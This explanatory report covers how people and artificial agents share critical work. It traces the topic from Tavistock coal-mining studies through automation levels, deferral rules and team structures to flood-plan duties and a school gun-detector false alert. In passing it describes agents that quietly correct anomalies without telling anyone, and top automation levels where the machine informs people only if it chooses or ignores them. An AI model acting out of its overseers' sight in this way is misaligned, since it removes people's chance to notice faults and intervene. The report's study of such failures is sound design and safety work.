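# Socio-technical systems of people and artificial agents: how critical work is shared and how it fails

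## People and artificial agents as one system

A human-agent system is a group of people, the artificial agents they work with and the organisation around both, treated as one system that performs a function. An artificial agent is software or a robot that senses, chooses and acts towards a goal with some independence, such as a program that picks which ambulance to send or a driverless taxi. Many of the functions that people now share with such agents are critical functions, which are services whose interruption or error endangers life, safety or essential supplies. The idea that people and machines form one system is older than any machine that could choose for itself, and much of it comes from British coal mining.

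### The coal face

In 1949 the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's newly nationalised mines, faced poor industrial relations, high labour turnover and high absenteeism, and the new mechanised "longwall" method was not delivering the productivity gains the Board expected (Guest et al., 2022). Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a fellowship there, published an explanation in 1951.

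Under the older "hand-got" method, a small group of men worked a short stretch of coal and did the whole job. Longwall machinery worked a much longer face, and managers staffed it roughly as they would a factory, with 40 to 50 men across three shifts and one task for each man. According to *Sociotechnical Systems*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's summary of the 1951 paper, teams could no longer see the whole job, morale suffered, and the men fought and blamed one another; managers couldn't see the whole operation either, so intermediate layers of supervision grew up between them and the face.

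Trist and Bamforth had reason to doubt that mechanisation made all this unavoidable. At Bamforth's old colliery, men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, were working with mechanised equipment in groups that ran themselves and swapped roles and shifts. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled low absence, few accidents and high output there. He also recalled that the regional board stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the 1951 paper. The board's stated reason was that such groups could never work on a longwall.

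In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On the "conventional" face, fourteen groups each did one task and were paid separately. On the "composite" face, all the men worked as one team, rotated through the tasks and split one pay packet equally.

| | Conventional face | Composite face |
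|---|---|---|
| Men in the team | 38 | 41 |
| Face time spent outside the main work cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Work cycles running late at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Of the 32 percentage points in the wasted time row, 25 were work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they didn't much mind leaving coal for the fillers to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton, and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who had to move the conveyor on the next shift. Management paid for the extra work, so nobody complained. Each group did what its own pay rate rewarded, and the face as a whole ran late two days out of three.

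The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Trist and colleagues warn that they compared only one face of each kind, and that the better conventional faces would probably outperform the worse composite ones. The composite men had also chosen their own teammates and worked under a different pay scheme, among other differences, so the figures can't show how much rotation alone contributed. A more closely controlled comparison looked at two composite faces in the same pit, with identical technology and the same pay agreement. One team rotated freely, while the other mostly kept to fixed places. In ordinary conditions, their output differed by only two or three percentage points. When the seam deteriorated and the work got heavier, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed places but barely changed in the team that rotated.

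Trist first called the lesson the "best match" between social and technical arrangements. His colleague Fred Emery later recast it as joint optimisation, the name that stuck. Machinery follows the laws of natural science, while people have their own purposes, and neither can bring coal to the surface without the other. A designer who perfects only one side will therefore get less from the whole. Let performance be F(t, s), where t is the technical arrangement and s the social one. Choosing the best t while keeping the customary s can never beat choosing t and s together, and may do much worse. How much worse is an empirical question, and the coal figures are an early attempt to answer it.

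### When the machine can choose

The miners' machines cut and carried coal. By the early 1960s Tavistock researchers were studying chemical plants and power stations, where, as Trist describes it, the worker now stood outside the technology, interpreting and adjusting it to keep a complex process steady. That work is mostly mental, and it can go wrong in ways that researchers won't find by studying pay and shifts. In 1979 the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania misread the state of their reactor. A relief valve had stuck open, but they thought it was shut because the light on their panel showed only that the electrical command to close it had been sent.

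Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded cognitive systems engineering with a 1983 paper, thought that choosing between human error and bad equipment was a poor way to explain a failure. They studied the joint cognitive system, meaning people and technology taken together as one entity that perceives, reasons and decides. At Three Mile Island, the system of operators and instruments lacked a piece of information it needed, the position of a valve. Researchers in this tradition tend to study work where it happens, in control rooms and hospital wards, because a laboratory test of the person or the display alone would miss how the two work together.

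Unlike a panel light, however, an artificial agent has goals and can act first. In some modern mines, software already decides, largely unaided, which loading point a vehicle should go to next. The people there have to keep track of the rock, as miners always did, and also of what the software is about to do and why. They may understand the rock but misjudge the software, and the software may be using out-of-date information about them. Because either side can now act first, each needs a way to tell the other what it is doing and a way to stop the other.

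All of this happens at boundaries, the points where information, a task, authority or control passes between a person and an artificial agent. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, argues for studying such agents as members of a human-agent system, not just as solvers of isolated problems. It calls for boundaries that let scientists step in throughout the work, not only at fixed checkpoints or when a finished product arrives for review. Researchers on disaster relief go further with "human-agent collectives", in which people and agents form and re-form teams with changing leaders.

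Engineers usually describe a person's place in such a system relative to a loop, the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person decides or approves. A person is on the loop when the machine acts on its own while the person watches and can stop or correct it. A person is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. In ambulance dispatch, a dispatcher who must confirm each assignment is in the loop, while one who watches the software send ambulances and can recall them is on the loop.

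These labels describe a design, and practice can drift away from the design. A dispatcher with five seconds to veto each of forty assignments is on the loop on paper and out of it in fact. (Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for someone who is still formally in charge but has lost track of events, which is a different problem and often a worse one.)

### Every part works and the town floods

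A hypothetical town has a flood-warning system with three parts: a gauge, a software agent and a duty officer. The gauge measures the river's level. Its specification requires accuracy to within a centimetre up to four metres, and a reading of 4.00 for anything higher. The agent must raise an alert when the river is high and rising, and withdraw it once the reading has held steady for half an hour. The officer must order an evacuation when an alert has lasted an hour.

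One night the river rises fast and the agent raises an alert. Twenty minutes later the water passes four metres, and from then on the gauge keeps reading 4.00 even though the water is higher. After half an hour of steady readings, the agent withdraws the alert. The officer follows the instruction and stands down, and the river comes over the wall at five metres.

Every part of this system was reliable. Reliability is the probability that a component does what it was specified to do under stated conditions, and all three parts did so. The system lacked robustness, which is the ability of the whole to keep performing its function under disturbance, including conditions that its designers did not foresee. Suppose that each part meets its specification on 999 nights in 1,000, independently of the others. The chance that all three do so on a given night is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.7%.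 The flood came on a night when all three parts met their specifications, so raising that percentage would not have helped.

The gauge should have returned "off scale", and changing its specification would be the right repair. But the specification looks bad only to someone who also considers the agent's rule, because a gauge that stops at its maximum is harmless if a person reads it and knows the river. After almost any accident of this kind, an investigator can find a part to redesign, but it is hard to identify that part beforehand, when different people wrote the three specifications and each was sensible.

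The example also suggests why adding backups doesn't always help. A second gauge of the same model would make a reading more likely to arrive, but it would also read 4.00. A second officer with the same instruction would also stand down. An officer with a view of the river and the authority to ignore the software might have saved the town. Trist adopts Emery's terms for this difference. Redundancy of parts means keeping spares for each narrow job, while redundancy of functions means having people who can do more than one job, as the composite miners could.

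### Are some accidents normal?

Safety engineers conclude from cases like this one that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be determined by examining the parts separately. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument, which owes most to the engineer Nancy Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow. Leveson's central observation is that accidents can happen when no component has failed, because of how the components interact and how control and information pass between them. She built a method of hazard analysis on this observation. A property that belongs to a system but to none of its parts alone is usually called "emergent". The town's safety is emergent because it depends on the gauge, the program, the officer and the river together.

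Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a subsystem's good record in one system can be weak evidence of how it will perform in another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was acceptable because it had performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX in key respects, and pilots did not know about the differences. Fatal crashes followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for more than a year.

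Perrow himself made a stronger claim. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot follow at the time. Processes are both hard to follow in this way and tightly coupled, so one event triggers the next with no time to stop and think. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they are part of the system's possible behaviour, even if they are rare. He also doubted that adding safeguards would solve the problem, since each one is another part that can interact with the others.

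Karlene Roberts and other researchers responded to Perrow by studying organisations that, on his account, should have been failing, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. They found hazardous, fast, complicated work with remarkably few disasters, and called these places "high-reliability organisations". In this report's vocabulary they are robust, because they perform well with parts that aren't fully reliable. Kroll and colleagues summarise the habits to which this research attributes their safety. Staff treat small irregularities as warnings and do not get used to them. Many people share responsibility for safety, but everyone knows who decides. Overlapping duties let people check each other independently, and managers watch for the confusion that overlap can cause.

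Accident records can't easily settle this dispute. Perrow's view allows long quiet periods, so ten good years on a carrier don't refute it, and researchers who choose organisations for their good records will naturally find good habits there. Perrow mainly argued that design cannot rule out accidents, whereas Roberts and her colleagues argued that people can make them rarer, and both can be right. They do conflict over redundancy, that is, whether one more check makes a complicated system safer or just more complicated. The flood example suggests that the answer depends on whether the new check can detect something that the old ones can't.

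The habits are also fragile. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Kroll and colleagues conclude from this that permission to dissent is not enough unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to act on dissent. Artificial agents probably strain these habits further. High-reliability work depends on people noticing small oddities and having time to discuss them, and an agent that corrects the oddities quickly and without telling anyone can remove the chance to do either.

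### What crosses the boundary

Whether a person or an agent makes a system more robust depends heavily on what passes between them:

- Tasks, when someone decides which work people will do and which work machines will do.
- Duties, together with the authority to carry them out.
- Outputs that somebody has to check, such as a suggested diagnosis.
- Requests for help, which a machine sends to a distant person when it is unsure.
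- Control, when a machine stops coping and a person has to take over.
- Errors, which can travel in either direction.

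## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Function allocation is the decision about which tasks go to people and which to machines. Every human-agent system involves this decision, even if its builders automated whatever was cheap to automate and left people the rest. Engineers who allocate deliberately tend to work backwards from the goal. In the procedure described by HFES, an American professional society for human factors research, they identify the conditions the system must satisfy to reach its goal, then predict whether a person or a machine would perform each function more reliably and cheaply. That prediction needs some theory of what people and machines are good at. The oldest theory still in use is an eleven-line list that ten psychologists wrote for American air traffic control in 1951.

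### Fitts's list

The list appears in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In it, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues compared people with the machines of their day.

| Ability | Better in 1951 | Better now |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | Machines, with the right sensor |
| Recognising patterns in light or sound | People | Machines, where they have enough examples |
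| Improvising | People | Disputed |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | People | Machines |
| Reasoning from particular cases to general rules | People | Machines, in many fields |
| Exercising judgement | People | Disputed |
| Responding fast, with great and precise force | Machines | Machines |
| Doing repetitive work | Machines | Machines |
| Holding information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | Machines |
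| Deducing and calculating | Machines | Machines |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Machines |

Fitts and colleagues had concrete reasons for the entries in their list of what people and machines each do better. The human eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night. A machine tries only the kinds of solution that its designer planned for. But when experimenters disoriented blindfolded pilots and then showed them their instruments, the pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin correcting the aircraft. Fitts and colleagues admitted that nobody could foresee what machines would later do.

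Since then, abilities have only moved out of the people's half of the table. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) already cited computers that beat people at recognising faces and reading lips under some conditions, and machine learning, in which a program draws general rules from examples. Language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, now recall far more than any person can. AI agents also improvise in a way that Fitts and his colleagues thought impossible for a machine in 1951. They try an approach that no designer planned, see it fail and try another.

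Judgement is the hardest entry to score. Fitts and colleagues used the term to mean drawing on remembered cases that resemble the present one without matching it, and AI now does this well where the relevant cases are on record. But a person at the scene often knows something that no record contains. A duty officer who can see the river may reason no better than the flood-warning software, but she can observe conditions that are missing from its data.

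Fitts himself came to doubt his list, and in 1962 called it "trivial and somewhat misleading", as de Winter and Dodou report. He also argued that when engineers cannot build a machine to match a person at some function, this only shows that psychologists don't yet understand how the person does it. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list as a theory that explains most of designers' choices, because designers automate a function if the machine does it better and otherwise see no point in automating it.

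This defence becomes less reassuring as the list of tasks people do better than machines gets shorter. Taken literally, the rule now gives nearly every function to the machine and leaves a person to watch it. Fitts and colleagues considered that one of the worst kinds of work for somebody who has to stay alert. They wrote that a person can't take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the air traffic for some time, and that long inactivity makes people bored and inattentive. They proposed instead that machines monitor people and stop them from breaking basic safety rules, for example by assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked roughly this way, with people moving the traffic and automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

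### Levels and stages

A designer using the list must give each function to either a person or a machine, and many real arrangements are somewhere in between. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale of ten levels for the ground between them. In a later and widely used wording, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
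3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

The person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. They are out of the loop from level 7 upwards, unless the action is slow enough for somebody to stop it.

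A single number for a system's level of automation leaves out a lot, because a system can gather information automatically and leave every decision to its user. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and give each stage its own level. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system airliners carry as a last defence against hitting each other, shows why separate levels help.

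| Stage | What TCAS does | Level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft | High |
| Analysing it | Calculates how soon each aircraft could come dangerously close | High |
| Deciding | Selects one manoeuvre, such as a climb, and coordinates it with the other aircraft's TCAS | Medium (4 on the ten-level scale) |
| Acting | Nothing, in most aircraft, since the pilot flies the manoeuvre | Low (1 on the ten-level scale) |

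Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers choose a level of automation for each stage by first considering its effects on people: mental workload, situation awareness (their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. Designers then weigh how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. A TCAS warning leaves the pilot some seconds to respond, so a low level of automated action can work. Some fighter aircraft have a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up to avoid the ground, because a pilot who has blacked out can't follow advice.

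Levels of automation describe a machine better than they predict how people will perform with it. TCAS officially only gives advice, but pilots are expected under aviation rules to follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, so they have less choice than "level 4" suggests. In twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people controlling complex industrial processes with automation, Jamieson and Skraaning found human factors models of little use for predicting performance. Cummings, an engineer at Duke University and MIT, likewise saw little progress in more than sixty years of efforts to divide roles between people and computers.

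### Automation changes the work that remains

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the design standard of the FAA, the American aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human formerly carried out. This definition assumes that the function stays the same when the machine takes it over, and that everyone else's work does too. Dekker and Woods (2002) reject both assumptions in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title uses a nickname for Fitts's list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a designer can't remove one task and expect the others to stay the same.

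In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts. More than a day earlier, its satellite receiver had lost the signal from its antenna and begun estimating the ship's position from speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. The autopilot steered by this estimate. *On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the grounding from the crew's perspective.

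The allocation was sensible by the logic of Fitts's list, since a satellite receiver fixes a position faster and more accurately than an officer with a chart. But fixing a position by hand makes an officer look at the coast and the buoys. With the automation, the officers mainly had to confirm that the ship was keeping to its planned track. Their display showed that it was, because the display took its position from the same faulty estimate as the autopilot.

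Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process can expand the problems with its human operators. The longwall managers had run into a similar problem, without computers, when they split up the miners' job.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the comparison itself, arguing that anyone who measures people against machines will come to see people as unreliable machines, to be improved by training, better design or automation. This is slightly unfair to the 1951 report. Its foreword supports the principle that machines should be made for people, and quotes a reviewer's warning against explaining human behaviour only on the model of a machine.

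A better reply from De Winter and Dodou is that Dekker and Woods's approach doesn't tell an engineer whether to automate anything. Dekker and Woods want designers to focus on how people and automation can work together, but somebody still has to decide whether the receiver or the officer determines the position.

In practice, designers can allocate functions first and then check the result for problems. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a project on digital assistants in aviation, describes a three-phase process in which designers break down the existing work into tasks and subtasks, allocate the functions, and then assess the risks of the proposed design. In the last phase, they could catch a problem like the Royal Majesty's before the system is built, provided that somebody involved knows what the officers used to look at. *Function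 allocation in complex systems* argues for involving a wider group, including the people who commission a system and those who will use it.

### Who can help whom

Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who design robots to work with people, developed a method called interdependence analysis that accounts for the objection and still produces a design. The analyst breaks the job into tasks and lists the abilities each requires. For each task, the analyst rates every team member as a possible performer: can do it alone, can do it but not with full reliability, can contribute but needs help, or can't do it. The analyst then rates the other members as supporters, according to whether their help would make the task quicker, make it more reliable, or be essential, or whether they can't help at all.

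Wherever support looks worthwhile, the analyst works out what the performer and supporter need to exchange. Each must be able to observe the other's relevant state and actions, predict what the other will do next, and direct the other where necessary, for example with a command or a warning. These needs become requirements for the displays and controls, and a designer who considers only whether the robot can do the task has no reason to meet them.

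In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people, after an air traffic controller and an automated system gave one crew conflicting instructions. The controller noticed late that the aircraft were converging and told a Russian airliner to descend. Moments later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued a climb command to the Russian crew and a descend command to the crew of a cargo jet. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

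The two TCAS units could together choose which aircraft should climb, and so could the controller. But the controller's screen didn't show the TCAS commands, so he couldn't predict what the cargo jet would do. The Russian crew received direction from both sources, and their manuals were unclear about which took priority. A table of who could perform the task would have shown apparent redundancy but not the danger, which came from what the controller and the TCAS units couldn't observe about each other. Regulators have since made clear that TCAS takes priority.

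Interdependence analysis still relies on Fitts's comparison of people and machines, however. Its ratings of who can perform a task make the same comparison in finer detail, and they go out of date in the same way. The work also grows quickly, because a designer has to consider every pair of team members for every task.

### Changing the division during operation

All of these methods can produce a fixed division of work, although the best division may change within minutes. Researchers therefore distinguish static from dynamic allocation. In adjustable autonomy, a person changes how much the machine does on its own. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews experiments that include a simulated search for hostages, in which an AI-controlled drone surveyed the area and a person decided whether to let it run fully autonomously. This keeps the person in control of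 the division, but choosing a setting is an extra task, and it is likely to come up when the person has the least time for it.

In adaptive autonomy, the system itself changes how tasks are divided. De Winter and Dodou describe a design for cars that estimated the driver's workload from the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road, and delayed messages accordingly. They doubted that its calculations would hold outside the laboratory. Other designs measure the operator directly. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews proposals for people who supervise swarms of drones in disaster relief. Sensors record the person's brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movement. Software uses these signals to estimate workload, and the swarm takes over tasks or gives them back. Studies in aviation and robotics suggest that such monitoring can help prevent overload and fatigue.

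Longo is more worried about the risks that come with it. An employer who collects these signals to detect fatigue can later use them to rank or discipline staff, and employees are seldom free to refuse. The system can infer the operator's state, but the operator may have no idea why the swarm has just taken over a task. Software trained on typical operators may also misclassify a neurodivergent person's ordinary signals as stress or inattention and take work away from them unnecessarily. And if the system removes difficult cases whenever the load rises, operators lose the practice they need to learn to judge them.

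Longo recommends that operators be able to see when and why autonomy shifts, and to contest or override the shift. This would make the shifts less opaque, but if the software is right that the operator is overloaded, reading an explanation and deciding whether to contest the shift would add to that load. Agreeing on the rules for these shifts in advance, and rehearsing them, would probably ease this problem more than a better display would.

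Learning to defer works case by case and needs no sensors on anybody. A model handles the cases that it is expected to judge well, and passes on those that a person is expected to judge better. Let m(x) be the probability that the model is right about case x, and h(x) the probability that the person is. Let c be the cost of the person's time, measured in the same units as an error. The model should pass the case on when

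h(x) − m(x) > c.

If c is 0.05, asking a person is worthwhile only where it would prevent more than five errors per hundred cases. The deferral rule has to be learned because nobody knows m and h beforehand. Engineers either estimate m and h or train the rule directly, using past cases for which they have the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer.

Take an invented hospital with 1,000 scans, a model, a radiologist and c = 0.05.

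| Kind of scan | Number | Model correct | Radiologist correct | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 98% | 95% | Model |
| Blurred | 200 | 80% | 88% | Radiologist |
| Patient has an implant | 100 | 60% | 90% | Radiologist |
| Very faint marks | 100 | 70% | 60% | Model |

The model alone would make 122 errors and the radiologist alone 104. With the deferral rule there would be 76, and the radiologist would read only 300 scans. If the model instead deferred every case on which it was less than 85% likely to be right, she would read 400 scans and there would be 86 errors. The extra errors would come from scans with very faint marks, which she reads even less accurately than the model does.

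The weak point is h(x). The hospital measured the radiologist's accuracy while she was reading every kind of scan. Under the new rule she sees 300 difficult scans and no routine ones, which is a different job. Suppose that her accuracy on these drops by ten percentage points. The total rises to 106 errors, slightly more than she made when she read everything herself. Dekker and Woods's objection applies to the formula as much as to the list, and a hospital that uses such a rule needs to keep measuring its people after the rule comes in. (How well people and AI do together in practice is a matter for "Checking what the machine produces".)

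### Team structure and who can notice a fault

Two teams that divide their tasks identically can still differ in which mistakes get noticed, because their members are connected differently. Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experiments on human-AI teams by four features: how the members depend on each other, whether their roles are interchangeable, who leads and how information flows. Information passes up and down a hierarchy in a "chain", while everyone communicates freely in a "star". Five types of team accounted for most of the experiments.

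| Type | Studies | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | Two members taking turns, one leader, chain | AI suggests a label for an image, person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles, shared leadership, star | AI navigator, human pilot and human photographer on a reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | Two members who need each other, one leader, chain | Person directs an AI cook in a video game |
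| Paired equanimity | 4 | Two members with the same role, shared leadership, star | Person and AI play car football on the same side |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members with the same role, shared leadership, star | Several people and an AI answer quiz questions |

Hughes and Habli did not measure who notices faults, but the structures allow some inferences. When an AI assistant makes a mistake, only one person can catch it. In some of these experiments the AI also had information that the person lacked, so she could do little more than decide whether to believe it. The flood-warning system was also a chain, and the officer at the end couldn't check the agent's conclusion against the river.

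In a star, where every member is linked to every other, an error is more likely to reach someone who can recognise it. If the AI navigator directs the aircraft to the wrong place, the photographer may notice that the target isn't there. A star of n members has n(n − 1)/2 links, against n − 1 in a chain, so a team of four has six links instead of three. The extra links help little if everyone is looking at the same faulty map. In the quiz experiment, each member answered alone before the team compared answers, so the AI's guess couldn't influence the others' initial answers. Interchangeable roles also help, because a member who can do a job is better able to tell when someone else is doing it badly. The composite miners had this redundancy of functions.

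Some teams used a third pattern, "hub-and-wheel", in which all information passes through one member. In one experiment, a person taught five drones how to move and corrected them when necessary. The person at the hub can compare all five drones and notice when one behaves differently, but nobody is in a position to notice that person's mistakes.

When a team has a designated leader, someone who notices a problem knows whom to tell, though the leader may be the one who is wrong. When leadership is shared, anyone can act, but each person may assume that somebody else will. The experiments provide little evidence about how this works in an emergency service. In 34 of the papers, the team was one person and one AI, often playing a game or classifying objects. No experiment had a leader outside the team, as an ambulance crew's dispatcher usually is.

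## Assigning duties and authority

In the hypothetical town that flooded, every task had a person or a machine to perform it. But nobody had a duty to check the river once the readings stopped changing, and the officer had no authority to evacuate anyone without an alert. Function allocation doesn't settle these matters, so somebody still has to decide who must make sure a task gets done and who may start or stop it.

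### Drawing who owes what

The software engineer Ian Sommerville and several colleagues developed a method for this called responsibility modelling. Lock, Sommerville and Storer, in *Responsibility Modelling*, describe it as a graphical technique for recording who is responsible for what in an organisation, with a risk analysis attached. Baxter and Sommerville, in *Responsibility Modelling For Resilience*, define a responsibility as an agent's duty to achieve, maintain or avoid a given state, within organisational, social and cultural norms. The agent can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. This role responsibility is assigned in advance and is separate from blame after the event, which "Who answers for harm" covers.

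Because the definition refers to a state, a duty can continue after a task is finished. Sending an evacuation text is a task that ends once the text has gone, but whoever has the duty of getting everybody out of a street must also find out whether the text worked and try something else if it didn't.

In the diagrams, a rounded rectangle is a duty, a name in angle brackets is an agent, and a line between them means the agent holds the duty. A label between two vertical lines is a resource, such as time, staff, equipment or information. An arrow from an agent to a resource means the agent produces it, and an arrow the other way means the agent uses it. Large systems need a hierarchy of these diagrams, because one drawing of everything would be unreadable.

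The analyst then checks what each duty depends on, especially information, including who produces it and whether the duty's holder could still get it in an emergency. A plan stored only online is useless to somebody whose network connection has failed. If one agent updates a document and another acts on it, the second needs to hear about changes or may act on an old version. Baxter and Sommerville also take keywords such as "not enough" and "too late" from HAZOP, a hazard study technique, and apply them to each element of the diagram. If the holder of a duty might miss its deadline, the analyst has to decide beforehand whether the holder should continue past the deadline or stop and help elsewhere.

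Another reason to concentrate on information is that many organisations build their systems from off-the-shelf products, whose behaviour they can do little to change. Sommerville, Lock and colleagues (2009), in *Deriving information requirements from responsibility models*, argue that it is useful for these buyers to ask what information their people need, and that a map of duties is an effective way to find out. A school district that buys a gun detector is in roughly this position. It can't redesign the detector, but it can decide who receives the alerts and what they should do with them.

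### The Carlisle flood plan

In January 2005, a flood swamped the police and fire stations in Carlisle, a city in north-west England. Sommerville's group modelled the area's emergency flood plans, and Baxter and Sommerville reproduce part of that model.

Their top-level diagram shows evacuation duties, such as coordination, and the agents who hold them, such as the police. No line connects one of the duties, collecting information about the evacuees, to any agent. The plan didn't specify whether the police, the district council or someone else should do it. Without that information, rescuers may search houses that are already empty, and relatives may not know which shelter to ring. Baxter and Sommerville think such gaps are a particular danger where several agencies work together, because every agency can know about a duty and assume that another has it.

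A second diagram covers the duty to start the evacuation. This duty belongs to Silver Command, the tactical level of command in a British emergency, which needs a risk assessment and a flood warning to carry it out. The Environment Agency, the public body that monitors England's rivers, produces both. The diagram makes it obvious that Silver Command depends on one organisation for the information it needs to order an evacuation. Baxter and Sommerville don't list this as a weakness, and it may be unavoidable. An analyst who applied "too late" to the flood warning would have to ask what Silver Command should do if the streets flood before it hears anything.

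They also observe that contingency plans in general tend to be inconsistent and incomplete, because they are long and may have several authors who wrote at different times.

This is modest evidence for the method. A missing name in a plan doesn't mean the job would have gone undone, since a sensible police sergeant might well have started a list. The people reporting the success also invented the method, and they don't compare it with asking someone to read the plan carefully. But the method requires little work. The checklists for each duty take up about one side of A4 paper, and assigning the missing duty before a flood takes almost no effort.

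### Six ways for a duty to fail

Sommerville identified six weaknesses in the way organisations assign duties. The examples here are invented.

| Vulnerability | What is wrong | Example in a human-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Unassigned | No agent holds the duty | Dispatch software logs the map errors that ambulance crews report, and nobody has to read the log |
| Duplicated | Several agents believe they hold it, and all try to discharge it | A dispatcher and the software each send a crew to the same patient |
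| Uncommunicated | A role carries the duty, but nobody tells the person in that role | The night radiologist is supposed to read the scans that the AI rejects, and doesn't know it |
| Misassigned | The holder lacks the ability or resources | A remote operator must judge the depth of floodwater from a taxi's blurred camera |
| Overload | The holder can't discharge every duty in time | One officer has a minute to review alerts from forty drones |
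| Fragility | Nobody can step in if the holder is unavailable | The only engineer who can switch off the flood-warning agent is on a plane |

Baxter and Sommerville add a seventh, conflicting duties, as when one person must both deliver a project on time and certify that it is technically sound. They also qualify two of the original six. Duplication can be a deliberate backup, provided the second agent understands when and how to act. People given a duty they aren't equipped for often find a way to carry it out anyway.

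The scheme handles authority less well. If authority counts as a resource, "misassigned" covers someone who has a duty without the authority to carry it out. But the table has no obvious row for someone who has the power to set events in motion and no duty to decide whether they should. That combination caused much of the harm at a school in Maryland.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

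On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The school's cameras fed a gun detection program made by Omnilert. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school.

The district then checks each alert itself. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), its Department of School Safety validates or cancels each alert and notifies the police only if it validates one. Principals and other staff receive the same alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness. The district gives the following timeline for that evening.

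| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

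The human check on the machine had worked quickly, but 17 minutes later police officers arrived, pointed guns at Allen and handcuffed him.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, gives a detailed account of the report. Investigators heard that principals had attended in-person training before the system went live, but couldn't verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The investigators warned that zooming in on a phone this way could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation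 only after speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General found that the district loses control of the alert notifications once the police become involved, which could create dangerous situations. Of the Inspector General's findings, this is the closest to the subject of delegation. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district agreed.

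The report also found no evidence of racial bias, a finding Allen's grandfather disputes. It attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while a company spokesperson blamed problems with the image, including how the bag was lit.

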